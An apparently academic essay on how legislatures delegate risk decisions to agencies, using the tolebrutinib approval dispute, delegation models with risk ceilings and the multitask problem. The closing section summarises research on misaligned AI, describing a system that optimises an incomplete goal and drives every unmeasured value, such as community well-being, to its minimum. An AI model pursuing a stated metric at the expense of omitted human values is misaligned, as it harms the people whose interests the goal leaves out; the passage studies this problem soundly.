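# Whether legislatures can safely set goals for agencies that then trade off risks to the public

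## What does a legislature hand over when it gives an agency a goal?

In public law, delegation means that a legislature gives an agency the power to make decisions the legislature could have made itself. Many of these decisions are about risks to the public. Legislators rarely vote on whether to license a particular drug, reactor or pesticide. Instead, they pass a statute that sets a goal, usually some form of safety alongside some benefit, and an agency decides case by case how much risk to accept in pursuing it. Lawyers and political scientists have long argued over whether the people who bear the risk keep any real say in these decisions.

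A dispute over a multiple sclerosis drug shows how much a goal can leave undecided. Tolebrutinib is a daily tablet for a form of the disease in which disability worsens without relapses. *Cenrifki*, the European Medicines Agency's public summary of the drug under its brand name, reports a main trial of 1,131 patients in which the disease progressed in 26.9% of those who took tolebrutinib and 37.2% of those who took a placebo. About one in ten people treated therefore avoided a lasting worsening during the trial.

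The drug can also injure the liver. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it. In its letter to the company, the agency counted six cases of Hy's Law, a blood-test pattern that warns of liver failure, among about 2,700 people in the late-stage trials (FDA, 2025). One of the six died after a liver transplant.

The drug-approval section of the US Code (official text on govinfo) requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to refuse a drug if tests do not show that it is "safe for use" as labeled, or if there is not substantial evidence that it works. Congress did not specify how much liver failure is acceptable in exchange for slowing a disease, so FDA had to use its own judgment. FDA noticed that tolebrutinib's benefit seemed to come largely from the 13% of patients who had active inflammation on their first scan, and those patients already have other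 approved drugs. The drug cut the rate of progression by about 65% in that group and by about 22% in everyone else, where the margin of error just included no effect. FDA also doubted that weekly blood tests would prevent deaths, since serious liver injuries had occurred even with weekly testing.

The European Union authorized the same drug in June 2026. EMA looked at the same main trial, noted that patients had few other treatments, and judged that early detection and close monitoring could manage the liver risk. It decided some months after FDA and may have had more follow-up data. Judging by their published reasons, though, the agencies disagreed less about what had happened in the trial than about how far to trust monitoring. The American refusal still stood in late November, when the neurologist Scott Newsome said in *BTK Inhibitor Trial Results in MS*, a panel with Longbrake (2026),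 that FDA probably wanted more data.

If the Europeans are right, FDA made a false refusal by blocking a drug worth its risk, and if FDA is right, the Europeans made a false approval by allowing a drug that turns out harmful. Giovannoni (2026), in *Tolebrutinib liver safety*, in effect accuses FDA of a false refusal. He is a neurologist who sat on the trial's steering committee, and he declares other conflicts of interest. His main point is that all six serious cases began within 90 days of the first dose, so a pharmacy could release tablets one week at a time for the first twelve weeks, and only after an acceptable blood test each week. He concedes that injury can accelerate between tests, and that the trials had too few cases to prove that weekly testing prevents the worst outcomes.

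With the same evidence, an agency can usually reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other, because a stricter standard blocks good drugs along with bad ones. More evidence can reduce both, but gathering it takes years, and for someone whose disability is advancing, a long wait is much the same as a refusal. It may never become clear who was right about tolebrutinib, because whether a drug is worth its risk depends partly on how people value mobility against a small chance of death. In principle, Europeans and Americans could each have the right answer for themselves.

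### The chain from voters to the agency

Social scientists describe these arrangements with principal-agent theory, in which an agent makes decisions on behalf of a principal. Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, a teaching text for law students, explains that a principal who checks every detail gains little by delegating, but that checking too little lets the agent pursue its own goals.

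Elected politicians are agents of the voters and principals to the bureaucrats, as Sasso, Turner and Li put it in *Hierarchical Control*. The sequence from the public to its legislators to an agency is called the chain of delegation, and in practice it often has extra links. Congress gave the power over new drugs to the Secretary, who passes it to FDA. There, a neurology division four steps from the voters compared liver failure with lost mobility when it weighed the case for tolebrutinib.

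Congress gives an agency a mandate, which is the goal and instructions set out in a statute. The agency's discretion is the range of decisions it may lawfully make under that mandate. FDA probably had enough discretion to either approve or reject tolebrutinib.

Bureaucratic drift is the movement of an agency's policy away from what the enacting legislature intended. It can be hard to identify because someone first has to establish that intent. Congress wrote that a drug must be "safe." FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that the agency takes this to mean that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, because every drug can do some harm. Congress apparently did not consider this drift, though one could call it that because "safe" does not ordinarily refer to a balance. In 2012 Congress ordered FDA to adopt a structured method for weighing benefits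 against risks, and added that the order did not change the criteria for approval.

An old argument holds that legislatures may not pass their lawmaking power to anyone else. *A Theory of Legislative Delegation* (Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson, 1982) traces it to John Locke, who held that legislators act as agents of the people, and that the people consented to laws made by the representatives they chose. Aranson and colleagues accept that no modern government could apply this literally, but they keep it as a benchmark, which explains why delegation needs good reasons.

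### Why legislatures delegate

The usual reasons for delegating to agencies are expertise, time and flexibility. Aranson and colleagues examine these, along with the desire for stable decision-makers, and find none of them convincing.

Expertise looks like the strongest reason for delegating. Someone has to read a trial's subgroup analyses, and few legislators could. Aranson and colleagues answer that agency heads do not necessarily know more than a senior committee chair, and that the real experts, the technical staff, could take policy direction from Congress instead. They add that technical questions of risk and benefit always involve a choice of values, which the Constitution assigns to Congress.

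I would grant them about half of this.

FDA's expertise is a good reason to have it estimate the chance of liver failure, but not a reason to have it decide what chance is acceptable. Still, legislators who wanted to decide that themselves would have to set acceptable levels in advance, for drugs and diseases nobody has seen yet. And when the evidence is as thin as six cases, it is hard to separate the estimate from the judgment of what is acceptable.

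Aranson and colleagues observe that members of Congress take on heavy loads of casework for constituents, and hire staff to do it, so their shortage of time is partly a choice. They also address the need for flexibility, using cable television as an example. Congress had based its regulation of broadcasting on the scarcity of radio frequencies, which cable made largely irrelevant. The Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission extend its authority to cable, but Aranson and colleagues think such a large change was a reason for Congress to reconsider the original statute. Their argument is strong for big surprises but much weaker for the steady arrival of new drugs and new data, because no legislature could pass a new statute each time.

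Delegating also lets politicians avoid blame, which is a less respectable reason for doing it. In one model that Aranson and colleagues describe, legislators satisfy an interest group by creating an agency with broad powers, and can later attack that agency for its inefficiency. Fox and Jordan's *Delegation and accountability* models a politician who cares about votes as well as results, and who can either set policy or leave it to an expert bureaucrat. It identifies conditions under which delegating gives the politician plausible deniability. Neither model measures how often blame drives real statutes, but both fit decisions about risk well, since either kind of error can leave people sick or dead. Legislators who delegate to escape blame also have reason to keep their wishes vague, whereas they would have reason to state them clearly if they wanted an expert to carry them out.

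### Four kinds of instruction about risk

Statutes differ in how they tell an agency to treat risk. The strictest allow no risk of a given kind. The Delaney Clause, part of US food law since 1958, forbids FDA to treat a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. A similar clause covers colorings. Even under these clauses, FDA decides which studies are sound and, in practice, when to act on them. It barred the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because of tumors in rats, but did not revoke its authorization for food until 2025.

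A legislature can also demand the lowest feasible risk. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Labor Department to set limits on toxic substances so that, "to the extent feasible," no employee suffers material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. The agency must then decide what an industry can manage technically and financially. When the department's safety agency limited silica dust in 2016, it chose 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air. It found that this level still left a significant risk, but that most of the affected operations could not reliably get down to 25. The risk that workers continued to bear therefore depended largely on what engineering could achieve, and nobody had to ask them how much risk they would accept.

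The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits for common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety." The courts do not let it consider cost. Scientists have found no level of fine-particle pollution at which the harm clearly stops, so any achievable limit leaves some harm, and the head of EPA has to pick one. In 2020 EPA kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. In 2024, with a different president in office and more research available, it lowered the limit to 9 without any change in the statutory wording.

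Drug approval is the clearest case of balancing risks against benefits, and it gives the agency the most discretion. FDA describes each assessment as case-specific. It considers how severe the disease is, what other treatments exist, how uncertain the evidence is and whether doctors can manage the drug's risks, and no formula sets how much each factor counts. FDA also weighs benefits and risks for the intended patients as a group, and acknowledges that it may refuse a drug whose risks some of them would accept.

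So a stricter instruction narrows an agency's discretion, but it also shifts some of that discretion from deciding how much risk to accept to deciding what counts as proof, as feasible, or as adequate.

### Three meanings of "safely"

Delegating such decisions safely could mean that the agency obeys the statute, that it decides as the public would with the same information, or that the resulting harm stays within what the public will tolerate. The difference between the risk the agency accepts and the risk an equally informed public would accept is called divergence. Courts can check obedience, but divergence is much harder to observe, because somebody has to find out what an informed public would want, and the harm may take years to appear.

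An agency can obey a statute and still depart from what the public wants. In 1977, after a study found bladder tumors in rats that ate saccharin, FDA moved to ban it, citing the Delaney Clause. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and dieters and diabetics objected loudly. The protesters were not fully informed, but they had heard about the rats. Congress sided with them and suspended the ban that year, even though FDA was applying a statute Congress itself had written. Later research indicated that the tumors arose through a process that does not occur in humans.

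The history of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug sold as Tysabri, shows the difference between a good decision and a tolerable result. FDA approved the drug in 2004 on one year of data. Within months, doctors reported cases of a brain infection that is usually fatal, and the manufacturer stopped selling it. Temple (2014), a senior FDA official, recounts in *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* that patients at a March 2006 hearing strongly favored the drug's return, knowing it could kill them, and that FDA's advisers agreed unanimously. FDA allowed it back on the market that June for registered patients only. The agency admitted in *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* that it did not know whether long treatment raised the risk of infection.

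By September 2013 there had been 401 infections, Temple reports. Among patients who carried antibodies to the virus responsible, the rate was no more than about 1 in 1,000 during the first two years of treatment. In the next two years it was 3 in 1,000, or 13 in 1,000 for those who had earlier taken drugs that suppress the immune system. FDA had followed the law and done roughly what informed patients asked, although the patients who testify at a hearing may not speak for the rest. Whether 401 infections was acceptable is a separate question. Temple thought the drug's return had plainly been needed, because patients had few alternatives in 2006.

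Opioid painkillers harmed many people besides the patients they were prescribed for. By statute, a drug must be safe when used as its label directs, and a painkiller can meet that test while many people take it in other ways, including people who never had a prescription. FDA now counts misuse, addiction and overdose among patients and others when it assesses these drugs. In 2018, when overdose deaths were a major issue in national politics, Congress wrote into law that the agency may do so.

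## Why would an agency choose a different level of risk, and how much discretion should it have?

Most formal work on delegation assumes that agencies and legislatures want different things and know different things. In *Designing Agencies*, a survey of this work, Gersen (2011) points out that the central problem disappears if either difference does. Legislators who knew as much as the agency could overrule its bad decisions, and legislators who shared its aims could leave every decision to it. When both differences exist, the legislature has to decide how much of the agency's knowledge to give up in order to limit the influence of the agency's preferences. Economists have a simple model of this choice that gives an exact answer.

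### The delegation model

We can place every level of risk that an agency might permit on a scale from 0, the strictest standard anyone would seriously propose, to 1, the loosest. Each case has a right level, w, which is what the public would choose if it had all the evidence. Legislators do not know w when they write the statute, and they consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agency studies the case and learns w exactly, but it prefers w + b, where b is positive, so it leans toward too much risk. The legislature's loss is the square of the difference between the level the agency permits and w, so an error of 0.4 counts four times as much as an error of 0.2.

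The legislature could write a single level into the statute. Its best choice is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, the variance of a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. This fixed rule makes no use of what the agency knows. Under full discretion, the agency always chooses w + b, so it is wrong by b and the loss is b². If b is 0.2, the loss is 0.040, less than half the loss under the fixed rule. Full discretion is better than the fixed rule until b reaches about 0.29.

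The legislature can also set a risk ceiling, which is a limit, fixed in advance, on the risk the agency may accept whatever the benefit. With a ceiling at c, the agency chooses w + b whenever that is below c, and otherwise chooses c. The average loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The first term comes from the cases where the agency can choose the level of risk it prefers, and the second from the cases where that level is above the ceiling. For any b up to 1/2, the loss is smallest when c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − (4/3)b³. Jain and Roy (2026) use this result in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* and trace it to work that the economist Bengt Holmström began in the 1970s.

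| Agency's bias (b) | Loss, fixed rule | Loss, full discretion | Best ceiling | Loss, best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The ceiling beats both extremes, as the example with b = 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.8 shows. When w is below 0.6, the agency chooses the level it wants, which is 0.2 too high. When w is above 0.6, the agency wants to exceed 0.8 but can't. The right levels in those cases run from 0.6 to 1 and average 0.8, so the ceiling is the best single guess for them. The legislature is in effect applying a fixed rule, but only to the cases where the agency wants the most risk. In the rest, it tolerates the bias because the agency's knowledge does more good than the bias does harm.

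A more elaborate rule would not help here. Suppose the legislature also banned the levels between 0.4 and 0.5. An agency that wanted a level in that gap would move to the nearer edge, going down about as often as up, so its choices would only become somewhat more scattered, with the same average. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) give more general conditions under which a legislature should let the agency choose freely within an unbroken range, and find that they hold when the two sides' preferences are similar enough.

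Legislators might instead keep the decision and ask the agency only for advice, much as Aranson and colleagues wanted. In this model, that is worse than full discretion when b is 0.2. If legislators know about the bias, they discount what the staff tell them, and the staff know they will. By Jain and Roy's formulas, the staff can then credibly report only whether w is above or below 0.1. The legislators respond with 0.55 if it is above and 0.05 if it is below, and lose about 0.061 on average.

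### What the model assumes

The calculation depends above all on the legislature knowing b. If it sets the ceiling at 0.8 because it believes b is 0.2, but b is really 0.4, its loss is 0.088, slightly worse than if it had written a fixed rule and ignored the agency.

Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, studies a principal who is unsure what the agent wants. His simplest example is a speed limit. Drivers know the weather, the traffic and their own skill, but some are reckless, so the government sets a limit that also slows safe drivers on clear roads. The more likely an agent is to be untrustworthy, the less discretion it should get. Armstrong also shows that the best range always includes the level the principal would have picked alone, however little the principal trusts the agent. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that a single ceiling for all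 agencies is best if the principal's losses rise steeply enough with the size of the error, even when the legislature could offer different terms to different kinds of agency.

Legislators can also try to learn the size of the conflict, b. Jain and Roy consider a principal who can commission a public study that reveals how large the conflict is likely to be. When the principal has committed to a rule in advance, the most valuable finding is that the conflict is large, because the principal should then take away the agency's discretion. If the conflict is certain to be small, a ceiling already works well, and the study is not worth running for this purpose.

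The model also assumes that all values of w are equally likely. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example where they are not. The right level is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chances, and the agency always wants 0.1 more. If the law permits only those two levels, the agency picks the right one every time, because the other is further from what it wants. The best ceiling, 0.9, still lets the agency choose 0.5 when it should choose 0.4. So a gap in the permitted range can help after all when the legislature knows that the right levels fall into separate groups.

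Jia's main result is that a principal who knows only the average of the right levels can protect itself against the worst pattern of cases by drawing the ceiling at random from a range chosen in advance. Any fixed ceiling performs badly for some pattern of cases with that average. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also arrives at random ceilings for some situations in which the disagreement starts small and grows with the level. A legislature is unlikely to set pollution limits by lottery, and Jia acknowledges that lotteries over legal limits are uncommon. In practice, a legislature probably needs to know something about the cases a fixed ceiling will apply to before setting one.

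Squared error treats too much risk and too little as equally bad, but the public may not. If it minds each excess four times as much as a shortfall of the same size, the same calculation puts the best ceiling at 1 − 2b. For b = 0.2, this lowers the ceiling from 0.8 to 0.6.

The model doesn't include payments to officials either. In principle a legislature could pay officials more for choosing lower risks, but Armstrong notes that principals seldom do this when they delegate such decisions. One reason is that officials have several tasks and would neglect those nobody can measure in favor of the one that pays.

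The most doubtful assumption is that the legislature wants what the public wants. Suppose the public prefers w, legislators prefer w + 0.1, and the agency prefers w + 0.3. The agency's bias relative to the legislators is only 0.2, so they would set the ceiling at 0.9, while the public would want it at 0.7.

In *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making*, Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet (2024) model this problem. Politicians from two factions disagree but also share a bias relative to the public. They can make policy by bargaining in the legislature, or the faction in power can run an agency bound by a mandate. When the shared bias is small compared with the disagreement, the public does better with the legislature, since each faction restrains the other and they can still agree on a response to a big shock. When the shared bias is large, the public does better with an agency under a narrow mandate,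 because the two factions would agree to set aside any limit if they bargained in the legislature.

This reverses the usual argument that legislatures delegate to gain flexibility. It also leaves unclear who would keep the mandate narrow, because both factions gain by loosening it. Dovis and colleagues conclude that such mandates are not credible if politicians simply want something different from the public, but can be if politicians want to bind themselves, as when a government tempted to let prices rise gives its central bank an inflation target. This suggests that a ceiling on risks to the public is more likely to last if legislators fear their own future decisions.

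### The approval threshold

Many agencies approve or reject a particular drug, plant or pesticide rather than choosing a level on a scale. The natural question is then how likely harm has to be before they refuse.

Suppose a product gives the public a benefit B if it is safe and does harm H if it is not, and the probability of harm is p. Approval is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average. This is positive when p is below B/(B + H), so that is the threshold for approval. If the benefit is 1 and the harm is 4, the public would want the agency to approve whenever the probability of harm is under 20%.

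Now suppose the agency gives harm three times its actual weight. It acts as though H were 12, so its threshold is 1/13, or about 8%. It refuses a product with a 15% chance of harm, which is a false refusal because the product is worth 0.25 to the public on average. An agency that gives the benefit three times its actual weight has a threshold of 3/7, or about 43%. It approves a product with a 30% chance of harm, although the public can expect to lose 0.5.

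An agency can therefore be either more or less cautious than the legislature wants, and the two problems need different remedies. A ceiling on risk does nothing about an agency that is too cautious. If the agency in the delegation model preferred w − 0.2, it would never ask for more than 0.8, so a ceiling at 0.8 would never constrain it. The legislature would instead need a floor at 0.2, requiring the agency to permit at least that much risk. In approval decisions, a floor would require the agency to approve anything with a low enough probability of harm.

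The threshold also shows that a constant b is a simplification. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 100, the public's threshold is about 1%. An agency that counts the harm three times over has a threshold of 0.3%, and one that counts the benefit three times over has a threshold of 2.9%. Both are still wrong by a factor of about three, but by far fewer percentage points than before. A legislature that sets a ceiling in percentage points therefore has to know how large a harm the ceiling is meant for.

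A single decision is not enough to show how an agency weighs harm against benefit. An agency that refuses a product may give harm three times the weight the public would, or it may use the same weights as the public but believe harm is more likely. FDA and EMA seem to have differed over tolebrutinib mainly in how likely they thought harm was. Only a difference in weights counts as divergence, because the comparison is with a public that has the same information as the agency.

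### What shifts the weights

Gersen reports that researchers do not know what a typical bureaucrat is trying to achieve, and lists bigger budgets, more power, reputation, leisure, particular policies and favors for private interests as possible motives. Several of these would change how an agency weighs harm against benefit.

Fear of blame tends to make an agency cautious when it approves products one at a time. Families, the press and Congress can trace deaths from an approved drug to the decision to approve it. People who die because a good drug never reached the market usually don't know that it would have saved them. An official who wants to avoid hearings and lawsuits will therefore give visible harm more weight than invisible loss, even if the public would weigh them equally.

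When regulating would start a fight, the wish to avoid trouble can instead lead an agency to leave the public exposed to an existing risk. Gersen observes that an agency may prefer to stay out of controversial areas, contrary to the common belief that agencies always seek more power. For years FDA maintained that it had no authority over tobacco, before claiming some. EPA argued before the Supreme Court that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and lost in 2007.

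Career plans can also affect how much risk officials accept. Those who hope for a later job with the firms they regulate may go easy on them, while those who hope to rise within the agency may avoid approvals that could end in scandal. Professional norms also influence the choice, often without anyone noticing. Statisticians conventionally accept a 5% chance of declaring an effect where none exists. An agency that uses this convention as its standard of proof holds a treatment for a fatal disease to the same test as a remedy for hay fever, although B and H are very different in the two cases.

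Industry influence usually pushes toward more risk. Agencies depend on firms for data and cooperation, and a large firm can often outspend an agency in court. Armstrong summarizes an older economic literature on capture, in which interest groups win over the officials who are supposed to regulate them. In that literature, the case for limiting discretion is that it prevents bad decisions and also gives groups less reason to spend money on influence, since the agency has less to give. A risk ceiling also reduces this incentive, a benefit that the simple delegation model leaves out.

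### When the firm cannot pay for the harm

In *How much discretion for risk regulators?*, Hiriart and Martimort (2012) analyze how Congress should delegate the regulation of a firm whose activity might injure other people. The firm can make an accident less likely by taking care, but nobody outside can verify how much care it takes. The agency knows more about the potential harm than Congress does, and is more sympathetic to industry. Discretion lets the agency fit its policy to the danger, but also lets it favor the firm too much. They conclude that Congress should give the agency full discretion if the firm is solvent, and only partial discretion if it is not.

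Solvency matters because a firm can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose an accident would do $500 million of damage, and a firm could cut the chance of one by a percentage point for $3 million. The precaution would save the public $5 million on average. A firm that would have to pay for all the damage would save the same $5 million, so it would take the precaution out of self-interest. A firm with only $50 million to lose would save just $500,000 on average, so it would not spend the $3 million.

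A firm that can pay for the harm it causes already has much of the incentive it needs to be careful, so an agency's sympathy for industry can do less damage. If a firm can't pay, the agency has to encourage care in some other way, such as rewarding the firm for avoiding accidents. The agency must then judge how large the reward should be, and one that likes the industry will probably be too generous.

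A chemical company that could easily pay for a small spill might go bankrupt after a large one. So if Hiriart and Martimort are right, the case for limiting an agency's discretion is strongest for the worst disasters, which are also where the agency's expertise is hardest to replace. Their result applies most directly to risks that a firm can reduce by being careful. It applies less to a finished drug, whose effect on the liver does not depend on how careful the company is.

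A legislature can also seek money from others, such as a firm's business partners, by making them liable for an accident. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005) finds, in an earlier model, that being able to seize more of a partner's wealth adds nothing if the regulator already controls the partner's dealings with the firm. *The public management of risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2009) recommends separating the officials who monitor a firm before an accident from those who investigate it afterward, to reduce capture. In the model, this separation also makes an investigation more likely.

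### Why a legislature might want a biased agency

So far we have assumed that the agency learns w without effort. In reality, officials have to work to find the dangerous pollutant or notice the pattern of liver injuries, while the public gets most of the benefit. Bubb and Warren (2012), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, argue that this is a reason to appoint officials who care more about the agency's mission than the person appointing them does.

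Bubb and Warren's model is about presidents, who choose agency heads, but the logic would apply to anyone who shapes an agency's staff. An official searches for something worth regulating and, if the search succeeds, decides how strict the rule should be. An official who gives extra weight to the benefits of regulation searches harder but then makes the rule too strict. Suppose the extra weight is 20%. Under the model's equations, each rule is then worth 4% less to the president, while the official's motive to search rises by 44%. If effort rose in the same proportion, the president would be about 38% better off overall. A small bias reduces each rule's value only slightly, because the rule is still close to the best one, and it increases effort a lot. As the bias grows, the loss per rule rises quickly and eventually outweighs the gain from extra effort.

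The president can do better still by letting a committed agency search for possible rules and having a more moderate reviewer decide how strict they should be. Bubb and Warren argue that US presidents use the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews proposed rules, in this way. President Obama chose Lisa Jackson, a self-described environmentalist, to lead EPA, and Cass Sunstein, a proponent of cost-benefit analysis, to lead the review office. EPA proposed a much tighter ozone standard in January 2010, and the White House stopped it in September 2011. On this account, Obama had an agency that searched hard for ways to clean the air, and he didn't have to accept everything it proposed.

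President Nixon's overhaul of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is an example that does not involve the reviewer. By 1969 the commission had a reputation for doing very little. Nixon's first new chairman, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed 18 of its 31 most senior staff within six months, and his successor hired people strongly committed to consumer protection. Enforcement increased sharply. In the late 1970s an even more committed chairman proposed restricting television advertising to children, and Congress curbed the commission's powers in response. Bubb and Warren offer these episodes as illustrations rather than tests, in a draft they describe as preliminary. Presidents also have other reasons to appoint committed people, such as pleasing their supporters.

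Review works less well if the agency can withhold its findings. Suppose EPA learns that a pollutant is less harmful than most. If it discloses this, the reviewer will choose a looser rule than EPA would like. If it stays silent, the reviewer will assume the harm is closer to average and choose a stricter rule. EPA has a reason to disclose only when silence would produce a rule stricter than even EPA wants. The president should therefore choose a less extreme agency when the hidden facts matter a lot, as they might in a very technical field where few outsiders can check the agency's figures.

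*Benefiting from bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) also finds that a principal can gain from a biased agent when information is costly. In their model, the best rule caps the agent's decision and also forbids decisions close to the one the agent would favor before learning anything. If the agent could choose that decision, it would have little reason to investigate. Forbidding it means the agent needs to find out whether a decision above or below the forbidden range is better.

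These arguments complicate the case for always making an agency weigh harm as the public does. An agency that gives harm three times the weight the public does will refuse too many products, but it may also be the most likely to discover which products are dangerous. If the legislature can separate investigating products from deciding how much risk is acceptable, it makes sense to leave the investigation to such cautious officials and give the decision to someone else.

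Bubb and Warren also expect this use of bias to make policy less stable. A president who favors regulation appoints people who favor it even more, and a successor who wants to undo their rules appoints people who are even keener to deregulate. Each side ends up with policies more extreme than its president would ideally choose. Review reduces the swings in policy, but it also reduces the drawbacks of extreme appointees, so the agency's leadership swings more from one president to the next.

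### Agencies or courts

A legislature that expects such swings could instead leave the unclear parts of a statute to judges. *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power* (Stephenson, 2006) compares the two options for a risk-averse legislator who cannot predict how an agency or a court would decide. An agency's decisions tend to share one political outlook at any given time and to change when the administration does. Court decisions are more mixed because different judges decide different questions, but precedent keeps each decision in place for a long time.

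Suppose a legislator is choosing whether an agency or the courts will interpret a statute, and each new decision has an even chance of going her way. If the statute raises one question that will matter for four presidential terms, a court settles it once, so she has a one in two chance of losing for the whole period. An agency decides it afresh under each new president, so her chance of losing all four times is only one in sixteen. If the statute instead raises four equally important questions that matter for a single term, the odds are reversed, because the agency's appointees decide all four the same way, while four different judges probably will not.

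Stephenson therefore expects legislators to prefer agencies for a few lasting questions and courts for many short-lived ones, but a desire for consistency can change this. Where companies have to make large, irreversible investments, frequent policy changes are expensive in themselves, which favors courts. Statutes whose parts have to work together, such as those that trade one health risk against another, favor agencies. A cautious legislator may even choose a court because it is more predictable, although she expects the agency's decisions to be closer to her own on average.

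The evidence that agencies change their readings of statutes more often than courts do is suggestive at best. According to counts Stephenson cites, the Supreme Court overturned its earlier reading of a statute about 50 times in 27 years, while federal appeals courts dealt with 24 revised agency readings in 1995 alone. He knew of no conclusive data on how often agencies change course for political reasons. EPA's tightening of its fine-particle limit in 2024 at least partly fits the pattern.

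Applied to public risk, his argument has a weakness that he does not discuss. Spreading political risk over time works if a good period can make up for a bad one. A stricter administration can tighten a pollution limit that its predecessor relaxed, but it cannot bring back the people who died in between, or a species that has gone extinct. When harm is irreversible, the prospect of the agency changing hands is less reassuring, so a legislator has more reason to cap the risk in the statute itself.

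## What happens when the goal rewards one result and leaves risk unmeasured?

An agency can accept the wrong amount of risk even if its staff weigh harm and benefit exactly as the public does, because its overseers may reward only part of its work. Congress can count the days the FDA takes to review a drug but can't measure how carefully reviewers read the liver data, and a mistake may take years to show. If Congress rewards speed, reviewers have a reason to spend less time on safety than they think is right.

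### Paying for one task out of several

Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation for why employers so often pay a fixed wage instead of paying for results. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would work harder on the basic skills tested and neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

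In the model, a worker divides time among several tasks and will willingly work a certain number of hours without a bonus. The worker doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so the employer can pay a fixed wage and ask for the division it prefers. If the employer adds even a small bonus for one task, an hour on that task earns more than an hour on any other, and the worker spends all the time on it. The best bonus is therefore zero if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners, who can check the completion date but not the builder's attention to detail, seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time.

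In a more general version, the tasks compete only partly, and the worker puts some effort into each even without a bonus. If the employer can measure speed perfectly but can't measure safety work at all, the best reward for a little more speed is

B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value of the extra speed, B₂ is the value of an hour of safety work, and d is the hours of safety work that the extra speed displaces. Suppose the extra speed is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of safety checks worth 30 an hour. The formula gives 10 − 15 = −5, so the employer should penalize speed even though speed is valuable in itself. If the two tasks help each other, as when a better database makes reviews both faster and more thorough, d is negative and the employer should reward speed by more than its own value.

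Drug agency reviewers seldom earn a commission, but their agency can gain money, staff and praise by working quickly. Reviewers also tend to care about safety for its own sake, so a small reward for speed would not make them abandon it.

Suppose a review team has 100 hours for each drug, which it can spend on finishing sooner or on checking safety. Each kind of work is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The public values speed and safety equally, and so does the team when nobody rewards speed. The team then spends 50 hours on each, which is worth about 14.1 to the public. If a reward leads the team to count speed double, it moves hours from safety to speed until an extra hour is worth the same to it in either use. It ends up spending 80 hours on speed and 20 on safety.

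| Hours per drug | Team's weight on speed | Hours on speed | Hours on safety | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 120 | 2 | 96 | 24 | 14.7 |
| 120 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 15.5 |

Doubling the weight on speed cuts the time spent on safety by 60%, but the public loses only about 5% of the total value because it also gets faster decisions. The loss would be far larger if skipping a few checks could allow a disaster.

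If the reward for speed comes with money for more staff, and the team has 120 hours per drug, the public ends up better off than before, even though the team spends less than half as much time on safety. The public would be even better off with the same money and no reward for speed. But a legislature may not have that option if the people providing the money want speed in return.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A drug agency could make one office responsible for meeting review dates and another for judging safety. Strong rewards can also be less dangerous when the person rewarded is an owner. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, but they lose part of the outlet's future value if they neglect it. Managers of company-owned outlets don't bear that loss, and they typically get no bonus for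 sales or profits. Agency heads are more like the managers, since many leave office before the harm from their approvals appears.

### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* how much damage an incomplete goal can do. They have AI systems in mind, but their model would fit any agent that pursues only the goal it is given. The principal, who sets the goal, values several features of the world but includes only some of them in the goal. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one feature only by lowering another.

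They first prove that if the agent's improvements settle to a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to improve something in the goal, so it would not yet be in a final state.

The lowest level might still be tolerable. A further theorem gives two conditions under which a fixed, incomplete goal eventually leaves the principal worse off than any given level. First, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Second, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure the second condition, because the agent keeps giving up things that have become very valuable to gain more of what is now nearly worthless.

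Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, or 20 in total. If the goal covers only revenue and engagement, and no score can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, or 14.1 in total. In their simulation, total value rises at first and then falls, so early success is poor evidence that a goal is complete.

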